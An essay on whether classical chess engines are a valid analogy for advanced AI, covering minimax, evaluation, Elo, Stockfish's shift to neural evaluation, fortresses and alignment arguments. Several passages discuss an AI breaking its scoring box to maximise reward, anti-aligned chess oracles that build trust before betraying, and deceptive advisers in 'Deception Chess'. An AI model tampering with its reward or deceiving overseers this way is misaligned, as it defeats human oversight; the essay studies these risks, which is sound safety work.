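# Whether classical chess engines are a valid analogy for advanced AI

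## How a classical chess engine works, and what an argument from it must show

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Two of the best known are Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish, a free program maintained by volunteers. Stockfish's developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. The basic design goes back to the American mathematician Claude Shannon. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he picked chess as a first problem for thinking machines partly because people believed that playing it well requires thought. If a program could do it, they would have to either admit that a machine can think or narrow what they meant by thinking.

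People who argue about advanced AI (systems that would match or outdo humans across most intellectual work) often reason from chess engines. Some infer that a more capable machine will win by moves nobody can foresee, others that a program can pursue a goal without having feelings about it, and others that a big enough head start in material beats any intelligence. Each inference goes from a checkable claim about chess to a claim about a different kind of machine. Judging that step requires some knowledge of how an engine works.

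### Rules, search and evaluation

A classical engine has three parts. The first is a complete and correct description of the rules, including which moves are legal, what each move does and when the game ends. Shannon listed five things a program must store to apply the rules: the placement of the pieces, the side to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (needed for castling), the last move (needed for en passant), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (needed for the fifty-move draw). The program can use these to generate every legal move and the exact position that results. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so these are the only positions that can come next.

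It follows from game theory that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw with best play. Shannon estimated that finding out which by following every line from the opening position to its end would mean examining about 10^120 variations, so engines look a limited distance ahead and then estimate who is better. They look ahead using minimax search. When the search stops before the game has ended, an evaluation function estimates who is better by giving the position a number.

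Minimax means choosing the move whose worst outcome, after the opponent's best replies, is best. Suppose the engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring the engine. After A the scores are +3 and −2. After B they are +1 and 0. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the engine, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0:

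max( min(+3, −2), min(+1, 0) ) = max(−2, 0) = 0

The engine plays B. It passes up the +3, the highest score in the tree, because only a blunder by the opponent would lead there, and minimax assumes that any opponent will make the best reply. Shannon's own illustration has three moves with three replies each. The lowest scores among the replies to each move are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move. A search two moves deep for each side repeats the same operation, taking a maximum of minima of maxima of minima. The order matters because the players take turns.

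Most of that work is unnecessary. Alpha-beta pruning finds the minimax answer without searching the whole tree, as the same small example shows. Suppose the engine searches B first and finds that it is worth 0. It then turns to A, and the first reply it examines scores −2. Whatever the other reply is worth, the opponent can hold A to −2 or less, which is worse than the 0 available from B. The engine can therefore stop searching A without examining the position scored +3.

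The saving depends on examining the right moves first, whether by luck or by good guesses. Had the search reached the +3 before the −2, it would have had to examine both. Shannon gives about 30 legal moves for a typical position, so one move and one reply make about 900 positions to score. If the engine tries its best move first, and tries a refuting reply first against every other move, it scores 30 positions for the best move and one for each of the other 29, or 59 in total. The chosen move has the same minimax score either way.

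This calculation assumes that all the opponent's replies have been listed. B is worth 0 because the opponent's only replies to it are worth +1 and 0. If there were a third, unlisted reply worth −5, B would be the worse move. This cannot happen in chess because the rules determine every legal reply. A planner without a complete list can run the same calculation, but the value it gets is not guaranteed.

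The evaluation function is where people's knowledge of chess comes in. The simplest version counts material. Using the traditional values that Shannon quotes (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3 each, pawn 1), and writing the opponent's pieces with a prime:

f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′)

A side that has given up a knight for two pawns scores −3 + 2 = −1. Shannon's fuller formula also subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of pawn that are hard to defend) and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, again taking the difference between the two sides. So a player who is a pawn up, with one more doubled pawn, one more isolated pawn and five more legal moves than the opponent, scores 1 − 1 + 0.5 = +0.5. Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates, and he thought that any chess principle probably has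 counterexamples.

The formula also fails in the middle of an exchange of pieces. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count at that point wrongly puts White nine points ahead. Shannon's solution was to keep calculating through the captures until the position is quiet, and only then apply the formula.

Material is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective. The objective is what the engine's makers want it to achieve, which is a good result in the game. Shannon's formula puts both on the same scale by giving the king a value of 200, more than everything else on the board together, so that no amount of material can compensate for losing it.

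### Measuring strength

Arguments from chess often lean on how much stronger one player is than another, and the usual measure is the Elo rating. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the expected score of a game between them, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player rated D points above the opponent the formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. With a 200-point gap, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.76, and with a 400-point gap it is about 0.91. At 800 points the exponent is −2, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

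An expected score of 0.99 can mean 99 wins and one loss in 100 games, or 98 wins and two draws. Similar Elo gaps can therefore come with different loss rates, as two matches reported in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* show. In the first, a new version of the program played 60,000 fast games against the old one, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing 27,264. Its score was 0.630, which the formula converts to a gap of 92.77 points, the figure the developers published. In the second, a match of 40,000 games with more time and more processors, the gap was 89.47 points. The new version lost 14% of its games in the first match but under 7% in the second, because the share of draws rose from 45% to 61%.

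A chess rating measures a player's results against a pool of players who play the same game and agree on how to score it. Describing an AI as "800 points above humanity" at running a company uses the number without the games that give it meaning.

### What "classical" covers

A classical chess engine, in the narrow sense, searches moves under exact rules and scores positions with a formula written by people. Deep Blue was one, and so was Stockfish until the summer of 2020. Programs such as AlphaZero also search, but they are not classical in this sense because they learned their evaluation by playing against themselves.

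Experts chose the concepts in Stockfish's formula, such as pawn structure and king safety, but the developers tuned and tested it with Fishtest, a system that plays huge numbers of games between versions of the program. Shannon had guessed the value of 0.5 for a weak pawn, whereas Stockfish's weights came partly from these automated trials.

Some writers use "classical" more loosely. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, has a single category for "classical/search" engines and traces a continuous history of classical engines from Deep Blue to present-day Stockfish. This is reasonable if the interest is in search, but it causes problems when an argument depends on the evaluation, because Stockfish changed its evaluation in stages while keeping its name.

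On 6 August 2020 the developers added a second way of scoring positions, a small neural network (a function whose numerical settings come from training on examples). They had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. The network is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", because a typical move changes only part of its input, so the program need not recompute everything. At first, users had to switch it on. Another patch that month, described in *Stockfish NNUE*, made the program a hybrid that used the network where material was fairly balanced and the old formula elsewhere. Stockfish 12, which the Chessprogramming wiki (2023) dates to 2 September 2020, was the first official release with the network and had it switched on by default. The developers estimated that version 12 would win at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost.

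Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation formula for three more years. The developers' note on deleting it, preserved in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, says that the formula took up roughly a quarter of the program's code. They were using it only for positions nearly decided on material, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. They thought it was probably the best hand-written evaluation anywhere. Removing it lowered the engine's rating by 2.35 Elo points in a test of 100,000 games. That loss measures what the formula added to the network and is little evidence of how well it played alone. On a chess-engine blog, *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) dates the deletion to 11 July 2023, and *Stockfish 16.1* (2024) dates the next official release to February 2024. The Stockfish team's note on version 16.1 describes the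 evaluation as fully neural.

Many arguments about "Stockfish" therefore concern a program that is no longer fully classical, and the reader often has to work out which program the author meant. The date is enough to tell before August 2020, and for official releases since February 2024, but between those dates even a version number may not be enough. Lichess, a free chess site, ran Stockfish 12 with the neural network on its servers, but offered users the same version as "classical, not NNUE" for analysis on their own machines. If Stockfish misjudged a position in 2019, its score came from a hand-written formula, and someone who tries the position on this year's release is testing a different evaluation.

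Stockfish's developers replaced its evaluation function but kept the alpha-beta search that uses the evaluation's scores. An argument that depends on the engine looking ahead therefore applies to both the old and new versions, while one that depends on people having written, and being able to read, the engine's criteria for a good position applies only to the old version.

### What makes an analogy sound

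The philosopher Paul Bartha describes the standard form of an argument by analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). One system, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so we conclude that the target has it too, or something like it. The premises never guarantee the conclusion, and good and bad arguments by analogy both have this form.

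In the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced a vocabulary for such comparisons, part of which comes from John Maynard Keynes. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann explain it in *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties they share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the properties they don't share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet known to be shared or not, such as whether molecules have the same cross section as balls when they collide.

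In this comparison, a classical engine takes the place of the billiard balls, and a language-model agent (a language model with tools, which acts on a computer to complete a task) takes the place of the gas. Both choose actions step by step towards a result that somebody has specified, which is part of the positive analogy. The engine has a complete list of legal moves and their effects, but an agent on a live computer network has no such list, which is part of the negative analogy. Whether a given agent looks ahead in any way that resembles search is often unknown, so that belongs to the neutral analogy. Most of the interesting disputes are about items in this third group.

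Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences does not show whether an analogy is sound. Bartha illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but we shouldn't conclude that congruent line segments do, because the shared rules have no bearing on whether things gather in groups.

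Hesse answered with three conditions: observable likenesses between the two systems, a causal link in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no essential difference, meaning that nobody has shown the target to lack the properties and causes that matter in the source. The analogy between heat and a flowing fluid met the last condition until physicists found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha thinks all three conditions are too strict. Mathematicians use analogies that involve no observable likeness. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Bartha also objects that "essential" means nothing until one knows what the analogy is for. This objection matters most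 for chess, because it implies that chess engines can be judged as an analogy for AI only one inference at a time, and that each inference has its own list of differences that would defeat it.

Bartha's replacement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the articulation model, has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature inferred in the target. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would prevent this.

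He illustrates this with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. To find out whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, we can check what the proof for rectangles uses. One simple proof uses only the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. The areas of a box's three different faces add up to half its surface area and multiply to the square of its volume, so the volume is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The inference from rectangles to boxes therefore holds, although boxes differ from rectangles in many ways that looked essential.

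Bartha, as Frigg and Hartmann report his view, holds that even a successful analogy can only make a hypothesis plausible enough to deserve a serious starting probability, because the facts about the source were already known. Hesse thought some analogies could confirm a hypothesis. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, doubts that there are general criteria for judging analogies and holds that each one depends on particular facts about the two systems. Bartha replies that this leaves no useful standard for most analogies. The dispute is less pressing for chess engines than for most subjects, because anyone can read an engine's rules and search, and a classical engine's evaluation is a formula, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the AI.

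We can test an inference from a chess engine to an AI system by asking which features of chess or the engine it depends on, and whether the AI system shares them. The usual candidates are exact rules, a closed set of moves, a goal that someone can write down, search, and a hand-written evaluation, and an inference may depend on one or several of these.

A chess program that examines every line deep enough cannot overlook a forced checkmate in two moves, because it has a complete list of the possible moves and can recognise checkmate when it reaches it. This guarantee depends little on the quality of the program's evaluation or on its rating. An argument that a capable AI planner will never overlook a short route to its goal must therefore show that the planner has the same features. An AI that schedules trains on a closed network has them if every permitted movement is written into its software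 and it searches all short plans, and the conclusion then holds for as long as the software describes the track correctly. The guarantee does not extend to an AI that negotiates contracts, because there is no complete list of what the other party may do.

Even without the guarantee, the negotiating system might never miss a short route, but somebody would have to show that independently of the chess engine. Playing chess well would not show it either. Ciancarini and Pareschi caution that choosing a strong move is not in itself evidence of planning, and when they classified the 84 groups of studies in their survey, they did not treat high move quality alone as a sign that a system looks ahead. They also point out that language models have no explicit search of the game tree built into their design. A language model and a classical engine may therefore pick the same move in the same position,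 but an inference that depends on search would not apply to the language model until someone had found out how it chose the move.

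## Shannon's exhaustive search and the problem of writing down a goal

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. His essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", in the April issue of the Southern Literary Messenger, was about the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that its owner, Johann Maelzel, exhibited as a chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding in the cabinet, but he based this partly on a mistaken general claim about machines.

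Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), discusses the claim in Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*. Charles Babbage had designed a calculating machine in which each step follows necessarily from the one before, so wheels and gears can carry it out. Poe objected that in chess "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". He argued that even if the machine's own moves were fixed, the opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them. *Poe Exposes Maelzel's Automated Chess Player, Part II* (Ellison, 2017) quotes his conclusion that there is "no analogy, whatever" between Babbage's machine and the chess-playing one.

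Poe had found a real difference between arithmetic and chess, but it doesn't prevent a machine from playing chess. The machine needs a rule for replying to any move its opponent makes, and gears can follow such a rule. Shannon mentions that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device in 1914 that played the ending of king and rook against king and forced checkmate whatever its human opponent did. Shannon also noticed that Poe had wrongly assumed a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, so he took the Turk's occasional losses as evidence of a human operator.

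Shannon's 1950 paper gave a rule for playing the whole game. From the current position, the program lists every legal move, every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on until each line ends, which the fifty-move rule guarantees. The program marks the final positions +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and works back to the current position by minimax. Because this search never stops early, it needs no evaluation function or proxy, only the exact rules, which include a way to recognise the result.

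The tree is too large to search exhaustively. Shannon's figure of 10^120 variations assumes a game of 40 moves by each side, with roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of move and reply, which gives (10^3)^40. He wrote that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, but this was a large understatement, since 10^120 microseconds is about 3 × 10^106 years. He also considered a dictionary with the right move for every position, but it would need about 10^43 entries. He therefore turned to the limited search and rough evaluation that later engines used. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after the paper without searching the whole tree.

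### Unlimited computing as a test of understanding

Shannon's procedure is an unbounded solution, meaning it would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky uses it in an argument about AI. He points out that any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. So if we can't say what program to run on the unlimited computer, we can't solve the problem on a real one either, because we don't understand what kind of work it requires. Poe was in this position because he lacked the idea of a game tree, so a more powerful machine would not have helped him.

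Yudkowsky thinks AI alignment is in the same position, because nobody can write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on a computer larger than the universe. He infers that researchers should first try to solve parts of the problem assuming unlimited computing power. Much work may remain after that, as it did in chess between Shannon and Deep Blue.

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a concrete version of this problem. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and you want as much diamond in the universe as possible, regardless of side effects. Diamond is clearly defined as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Soares asked what program you would run.

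The program would have to build a model of the world from its observations, predict the results of different plans, and rank those results by how much diamond they contain. To rank them, it must find the carbon atoms in its own model, even after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons and rebuilds the model accordingly. Soares said that nobody knew how to write this, even by brute force. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because its programmers chose how to represent the board, and the king is always recorded in the place they set aside for it.

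By contrast, Soares thought people did know how to solve computer vision by brute force, if they had an indestructible box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A program could consider every possible mechanism for the box up to some size, discard those that conflict with its observations, and give the answers that should score well according to the remaining ones. The box has to be indestructible because the program chooses its actions only by score. If it could break the box open and set the score to its maximum, an exhaustive search would probably find that plan and select it.

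### AIXI and the wall around the player

Soares's vision program is a cut-down version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *The Problem with AIXI* describes AIXI as an agent that assigns probabilities to hypotheses using Ray Solomonoff's method, updates them on its observations and rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The hypotheses are computer programs that might be generating what the agent observes. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

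Like Shannon's exhaustive search, AIXI could never be run, but it doesn't need the rules in advance. The chess procedure assumes the opponent's best reply, while AIXI averages over everything its environment might do, weighted by probability. An unbounded solution therefore doesn't require exact rules. AIXI still needs a goal expressed as a number, the reward, which arrives through a channel its designers have chosen.

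It also keeps the chess program's separation from its surroundings. The agent receives observations and rewards and sends out actions, but nothing in the environment can change how it chooses. Likewise, no legal chess move can alter the program's code or remove its processor, although the computer running the program is not separated from its surroundings in this way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as though it were cleanly separated from its environment.

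AIXI can be defined only because the agent is separate from its environment. It must consider every computable environment but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain a complete copy of the agent. A real AI system is a small part of the world it has to model, and it runs on hardware that its own actions can damage. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head. He says that once the theory allows for this, nobody has a solution even with unlimited computing power.

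He still regards AIXI as a landmark. Because Hutter specified the agent completely, critics could work out that it would be dangerous, and nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else.

Yudkowsky also warns that this kind of analysis can go wrong. Nobody can run the program, so errors that a test would have exposed can survive. A theorist may also use a symbol for the thing that needs explaining. He imagines a programmer who designs a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of each move. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, uses random numbers as a placeholder for goodness, and then discovers that there is nothing to replace them with.

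A solution can also assume away the hard part. Suppose an AI must decide whether to build a successor that will keep its goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly and check everything the successor would do. But an exact simulator has to be larger than what it simulates, so this works only for successors smaller than their makers. The interesting case is a more capable successor. Yudkowsky advises saying exactly what the solution left out, making that a requirement, and trying again. He treats a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign.

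The same thing can happen with AIXI's wall. A theorist might add a term for "all effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware" to the formula without saying how to compute it. The formula would then look complete, but nobody could turn it into a program.

### A written goal and a trained one

Chess passes Yudkowsky's test easily because its rules define the objective. Checkmate means that the side to move is in check and has no legal move. A program that can already generate legal moves needs only a line or two more:

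if in_check(side) and not legal_moves(side): side has lost

The developers of a language model also write code, but no line of it defines the finished system's objective. Their code runs a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, first so that the model predicts text better and then so that its answers score higher with human raters or automatic checks. Whatever objective the system ends up with comes out of this process. The score is a proxy, as Shannon's count of material was. Shannon could always play the game out and see who won, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether an AI system is benevolent.

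Whatever works on a real computer would work on an unlimited one. But a training run is also a program, and the people who write it don't have to understand what it produces. So they might be able to get a solution by training even if they can't write one down.

The success of language models is consistent with Soares's argument, because he had already listed language and vision among the problems that brute force could solve, given a box that scored the answers. Training also requires a score, and for benevolence we lack one that stays correct when the system is capable enough to influence it.

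Jacob Cannell argued against unbounded solutions in the comments on Soares's post. He compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations, judge them by experiment and rarely prove anything. He thought assuming unlimited computing might even make the problem harder. A program with that much computing power would extrapolate its model of the world very far, and defining what is good across a model that large might be hopeless. Children start with a small model and simple values, and both grow together. He proposed testing for safety early, with a population of childlike AIs, and letting the safest designs spread as the systems became more capable.

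Soares replied that he wasn't looking for exact answers and would have accepted a heavily statistical solution, since even AIXI only guesses at its environment. He added that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because a program can leave it unused. Cannell answered that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right idea. Another commenter agreed that the assumption could direct attention to the wrong questions. The puzzle about carbon atoms, for example, may come from imagining an agent with one true model of the world, whereas a limited agent would switch between several models as needed.

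They also disagreed about history. Soares pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of improvised rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, a general way of reasoning under uncertainty, which made a whole class of those rules obsolete. Before that, the builders of expert systems could have said that reality was too messy for theory. Cannell remembered graphical models taking over only a few applications, such as medical diagnosis. In most fields, he recalled, the improvised systems lasted for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

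Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to walk him through an algorithm, and asked whether Cannell instead expected to hear that it was just a big neural network trained for a long time. The second answer is much closer to how developers have since built language models, so Cannell was more accurate about how people would reach capable AI.

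His proposal for safety has less support. It relies on tests, and Soares's post gives a good example of what tests can miss. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design was in effect a radio, which picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation of the circuit board that left out radio waves would not have revealed this. A chess simulator can't have such a gap, because the rules define the game completely. For an AI that acts in the world, passing a test is reassuring only to the extent that the test includes everything that will matter later.

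Yudkowsky and Soares now think that their past alignment research failed. This is some evidence that the method isn't practical, but it doesn't show that training will succeed where they failed. A problem that experts haven't solved even in simplified form may just be hard.

### Advisers with a known goal

A written goal also makes it possible to build a system with a bad goal on purpose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes doing this by training two kinds of chess oracle, both much stronger than the player they advise. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can affect the world only by sending messages. The friendly kind gets its reward when the player wins, and the anti-aligned kind when the player loses. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one is giving the advice.

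Training would involve four AI players: an advisee, an opponent and the two oracles. The advisee has to be a machine at first because training takes millions of games, though people could replace it later. Miller and colleagues wanted the opponent to train separately, with no information about the oracles, because we would first ask a powerful AI about problems like curing cancer, not about beating an opponent who knew the AI existed. To see whether the advice influenced the advisee, they would have it choose a move before receiving the advice, then allow it only to keep that move or switch to one an oracle suggested.

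The main result would be the probability of a friendly oracle below which the advisee ignores its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of untrusted AI than one of 20%. The experiment must avoid situations in which even bad odds justify blind trust. For example, if a prize is behind one of N doors and the oracle knows which, a player who guesses has a 1/N chance of finding it, so following the advice is the better choice whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly is above 1/N. Similarly, a player in a hopeless chess position has little to lose by following the oracle's advice.

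Miller and colleagues use another game with doors to show when a friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and the oracle gives advice before each. One door hides a great prize, one a small prize, and the rest nothing. If friendly oracles are common enough, the friendly one points to the great prize first and the player trusts it from then on. An anti-aligned oracle won't copy this, because it would lose more by giving away the great prize than it could gain afterwards.

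If the game also has a trap that does more harm than the great prize does good, but only when the player opens its door second, the anti-aligned oracle can give away the prize to win trust and still do net harm. No first piece of advice can therefore prove that an oracle is friendly. Chess seems closer to the game with the trap, since twenty good moves don't make up for one that loses the queen.

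The proposal depends on the written goal at every step. The builders know what each oracle's training rewards, and the result of the game shows whether the advice helped. A trained AI whose objective is unknown could have many objectives besides "friendly" and "the exact opposite". Miller and colleagues suggested studying some of these too, such as an oracle whose objective depends only on whether the opponent's queen gets captured. They acknowledged that the training would not help against an AI that could manipulate its controllers into acting against their own interests, and they worried that outwitting a chess oracle might make developers overconfident.

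Nobody seems to have trained such oracles. The nearest experiment used human advisers. *Deception Chess* (2023) reports a game in which a weak player, Alex, faced the chess program Komodo 12 with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. The organiser, who writes as Zane, put Alex's rating very roughly at 800 to 900, the advisers' at up to 1,500 to 1,600, and Komodo's at 1,200 to 1,300. At a gap of 400 points, Alex's expected score without help would have been about 0.09.

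Alex won but misjudged which adviser was honest, giving a 70% chance that it was aphyer, one of the deceivers. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and had not tried to test the advisers. Judging a suggested move turned out to be much easier than finding a good one.

The deceivers' own mistakes also helped. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but Komodo played so badly that the game ended before he could. At move 21, Aphyer made up a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to steer Alex away from what he thought was the best move. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious blunder.

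In the second game, a beginner named Max lost to a weaker version of Komodo, again with one honest adviser and two deceivers. The decisive mistake was a capture that one of the deceivers recommended and the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time, made the capture and lost his queen. Afterwards he said he was sure this adviser had been lying. He had also been confused about chess notation and thought there was only one liar.

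Zane never organised a third game, and two games with such different players are weak evidence. In the same month, Richard Willis's *AI debate* invited club-level players to judge a written debate between two imaginary AIs about a chess position.

The organisers of the deception games also had to forbid the advisers from playing out their rival suggestions against each other while the advisee watched to see which side won. Chess makes this easy, given enough time, but Zane ruled it out because nobody can test a plan for advanced AI on a spare world first. The ban was hard to enforce, since an adviser who explains why a move fails is already playing out part of the game.

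## Blocked positions that Stockfish misjudges

Unlike Shannon's exhaustive search, Stockfish has to rely on its evaluation, and a beginner can judge some positions better. In one example, eight white pawns and eight black pawns are locked in a zigzag across the board, so that no pawn can move. White also has a queen. Black has only a king behind its pawns, where it can move freely. The queen can't get past the zigzag, and every black pawn it could capture is protected by another, so the most White can do is give up the queen for a pawn. The game is a draw, although White is nine points ahead on Shannon's count.

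Chess players call this a fortress. Tsvetkov gave the example in *Endgame fortress handling*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers. *Diversifying AI* (2023) has a more extreme example, in which Black is ahead by five rooks and a bishop (28 points) but can't win because the bishop is stuck and blocks the rooks. That position could not arise in a real game, since Black also has seven pawns and so can have promoted at most one.

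The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* bases an argument about AI on a fortress position. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish scored the position as clearly winning for White. The author played out the moves, and the score stayed wrong until the engine's search reached a draw by the fifty-move rule.

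That delay is an example of the horizon effect, in which an event beyond the depth of the search has no influence on the score. In a fortress, the only thing that changes is the count towards the fifty-move draw, which comes after 100 half-moves. An engine that looks 37 half-moves ahead will first find the draw after 63 half-moves. Before that, White is a queen up in every position the engine evaluates.

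The engine may then delay the draw beyond its search horizon. A capture or pawn move restarts the fifty-move count, so if White can give up a rook for a pawn and still be ahead in the engine's evaluation, minimax will score that above a guaranteed draw.

Fortresses also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned its evaluation by self-play. Leela was losing but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers say +3 corresponds to roughly a 99% chance of winning. A larger network they trained gave the same position a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its weight on the only move that holds the draw.

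This game is a counterexample to the essay's claim that Leela does no better than Stockfish on such positions. But Monroe and Chalmers picked it to show off their own networks, and one game isn't enough to establish how often Leela judges fortresses correctly. It does show that the problem persisted after Stockfish moved from a hand-written formula to a neural network.

### Why the fault has lasted

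A commenter on the essay gave the usual explanation. Every change to Stockfish has to pass Fishtest's trial games. Fortresses are rare, and the commenter said that code to detect them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a version of Stockfish that handled fortresses correctly but was slightly weaker overall.

Tsvetkov had proposed a fix of this kind, in which the engine would treat a position as a draw if few pieces remain, one side is ahead by more than three pawns, and its score has not risen by more than half a pawn in ten moves. He expected this to gain no Elo and perhaps lose half a point, but thought it would make the engine's play look more human. Another programmer remembered a Stockfish patch that gradually lowered the score when neither side made progress, and Tsvetkov said it had failed its test. H.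 G. Muller replied that waiting ten moves was unnecessary, because the engine could detect a blocked position at once from simple features such as interlocked pawn chains.

The same discussion includes a test of 45 engines on eight fortress positions, with one second for each position. An engine got full marks for an evaluation within half a pawn of zero. The best engine got 67% of the points, Stockfish came eighth with 37%, and 27 engines got less than 20%.

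Stockfish's developers did work on fortresses when doing so made the engine stronger. In August 2020 they restored a rule for searching some lines more deeply "for fortress keeping", according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0633* (2020). They had removed the rule when Stockfish evaluated positions only with a hand-written formula, but it became useful again with the neural network. In the longer of two tests, the new version won 1,013 games, lost 891 and drew 12,512, a gain of about three Elo points.

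Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* records a later patch to the hybrid version of Stockfish, which still used the old formula in lopsided positions. The developers wrote that this formula was "just bad" in some fortresses. They made the program switch to the network sooner when the pieces were only shuffling, partly to waste less time on those lines. In the longest test, the patched version won 2,326 games, lost 2,143 and drew 69,147, a gain of less than one Elo point.

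The commenter was broadly right about the incentives, but the developers sometimes accept changes that don't make Stockfish stronger. In April 2025 they fixed its handling of a rare kind of stalemate that follows the capture of a side's last rook or queen. According to their note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025), the fix gains no Elo but stops Stockfish from losing or drawing games in an awkward way.

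### When searching deeper helps

Material is a proxy for winning, but in a fortress the side with more material can't win. Searching deeper usually corrects for a faulty proxy in chess. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that this isn't true of games in general. He described an infinite class of game trees on which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random. Researchers call this minimax pathology.

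Suppose every position is either won or lost for the engine, and its evaluation of each one has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. It is the engine's turn, and it has two possible moves.

If both continuations lose, the position is lost. The engine misreads it if it mistakes either continuation for a win:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

If one continuation wins and the other loses, the position is won. The engine misreads it only if it mistakes the winning continuation for a loss and reads the losing one correctly:

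0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

So looking one move further nearly doubles the error rate for the lost position, from 10% to 19%, and barely reduces it for the won one. Taking a maximum favours positions that the evaluation scores too high. The error rate for a lost position rises with the number of moves, and with 30 losing continuations, close to Shannon's figure for a typical position, it would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

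The next case adds a move by the opponent before the engine's. The opponent has two replies, and each leads to a position in which the engine has two continuations. If each of those positions has one winning and one losing continuation, the engine can always win, but it misjudges the whole tree 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, of the time. If all four final positions are wins, it misjudges the tree 2% of the time, and if all four are losses, about 4%. Searching two half-moves deeper therefore raises the error rate from 10% to 17% when wins and losses are mixed, but lowers it to 2–4% when neighbouring positions have the same result.

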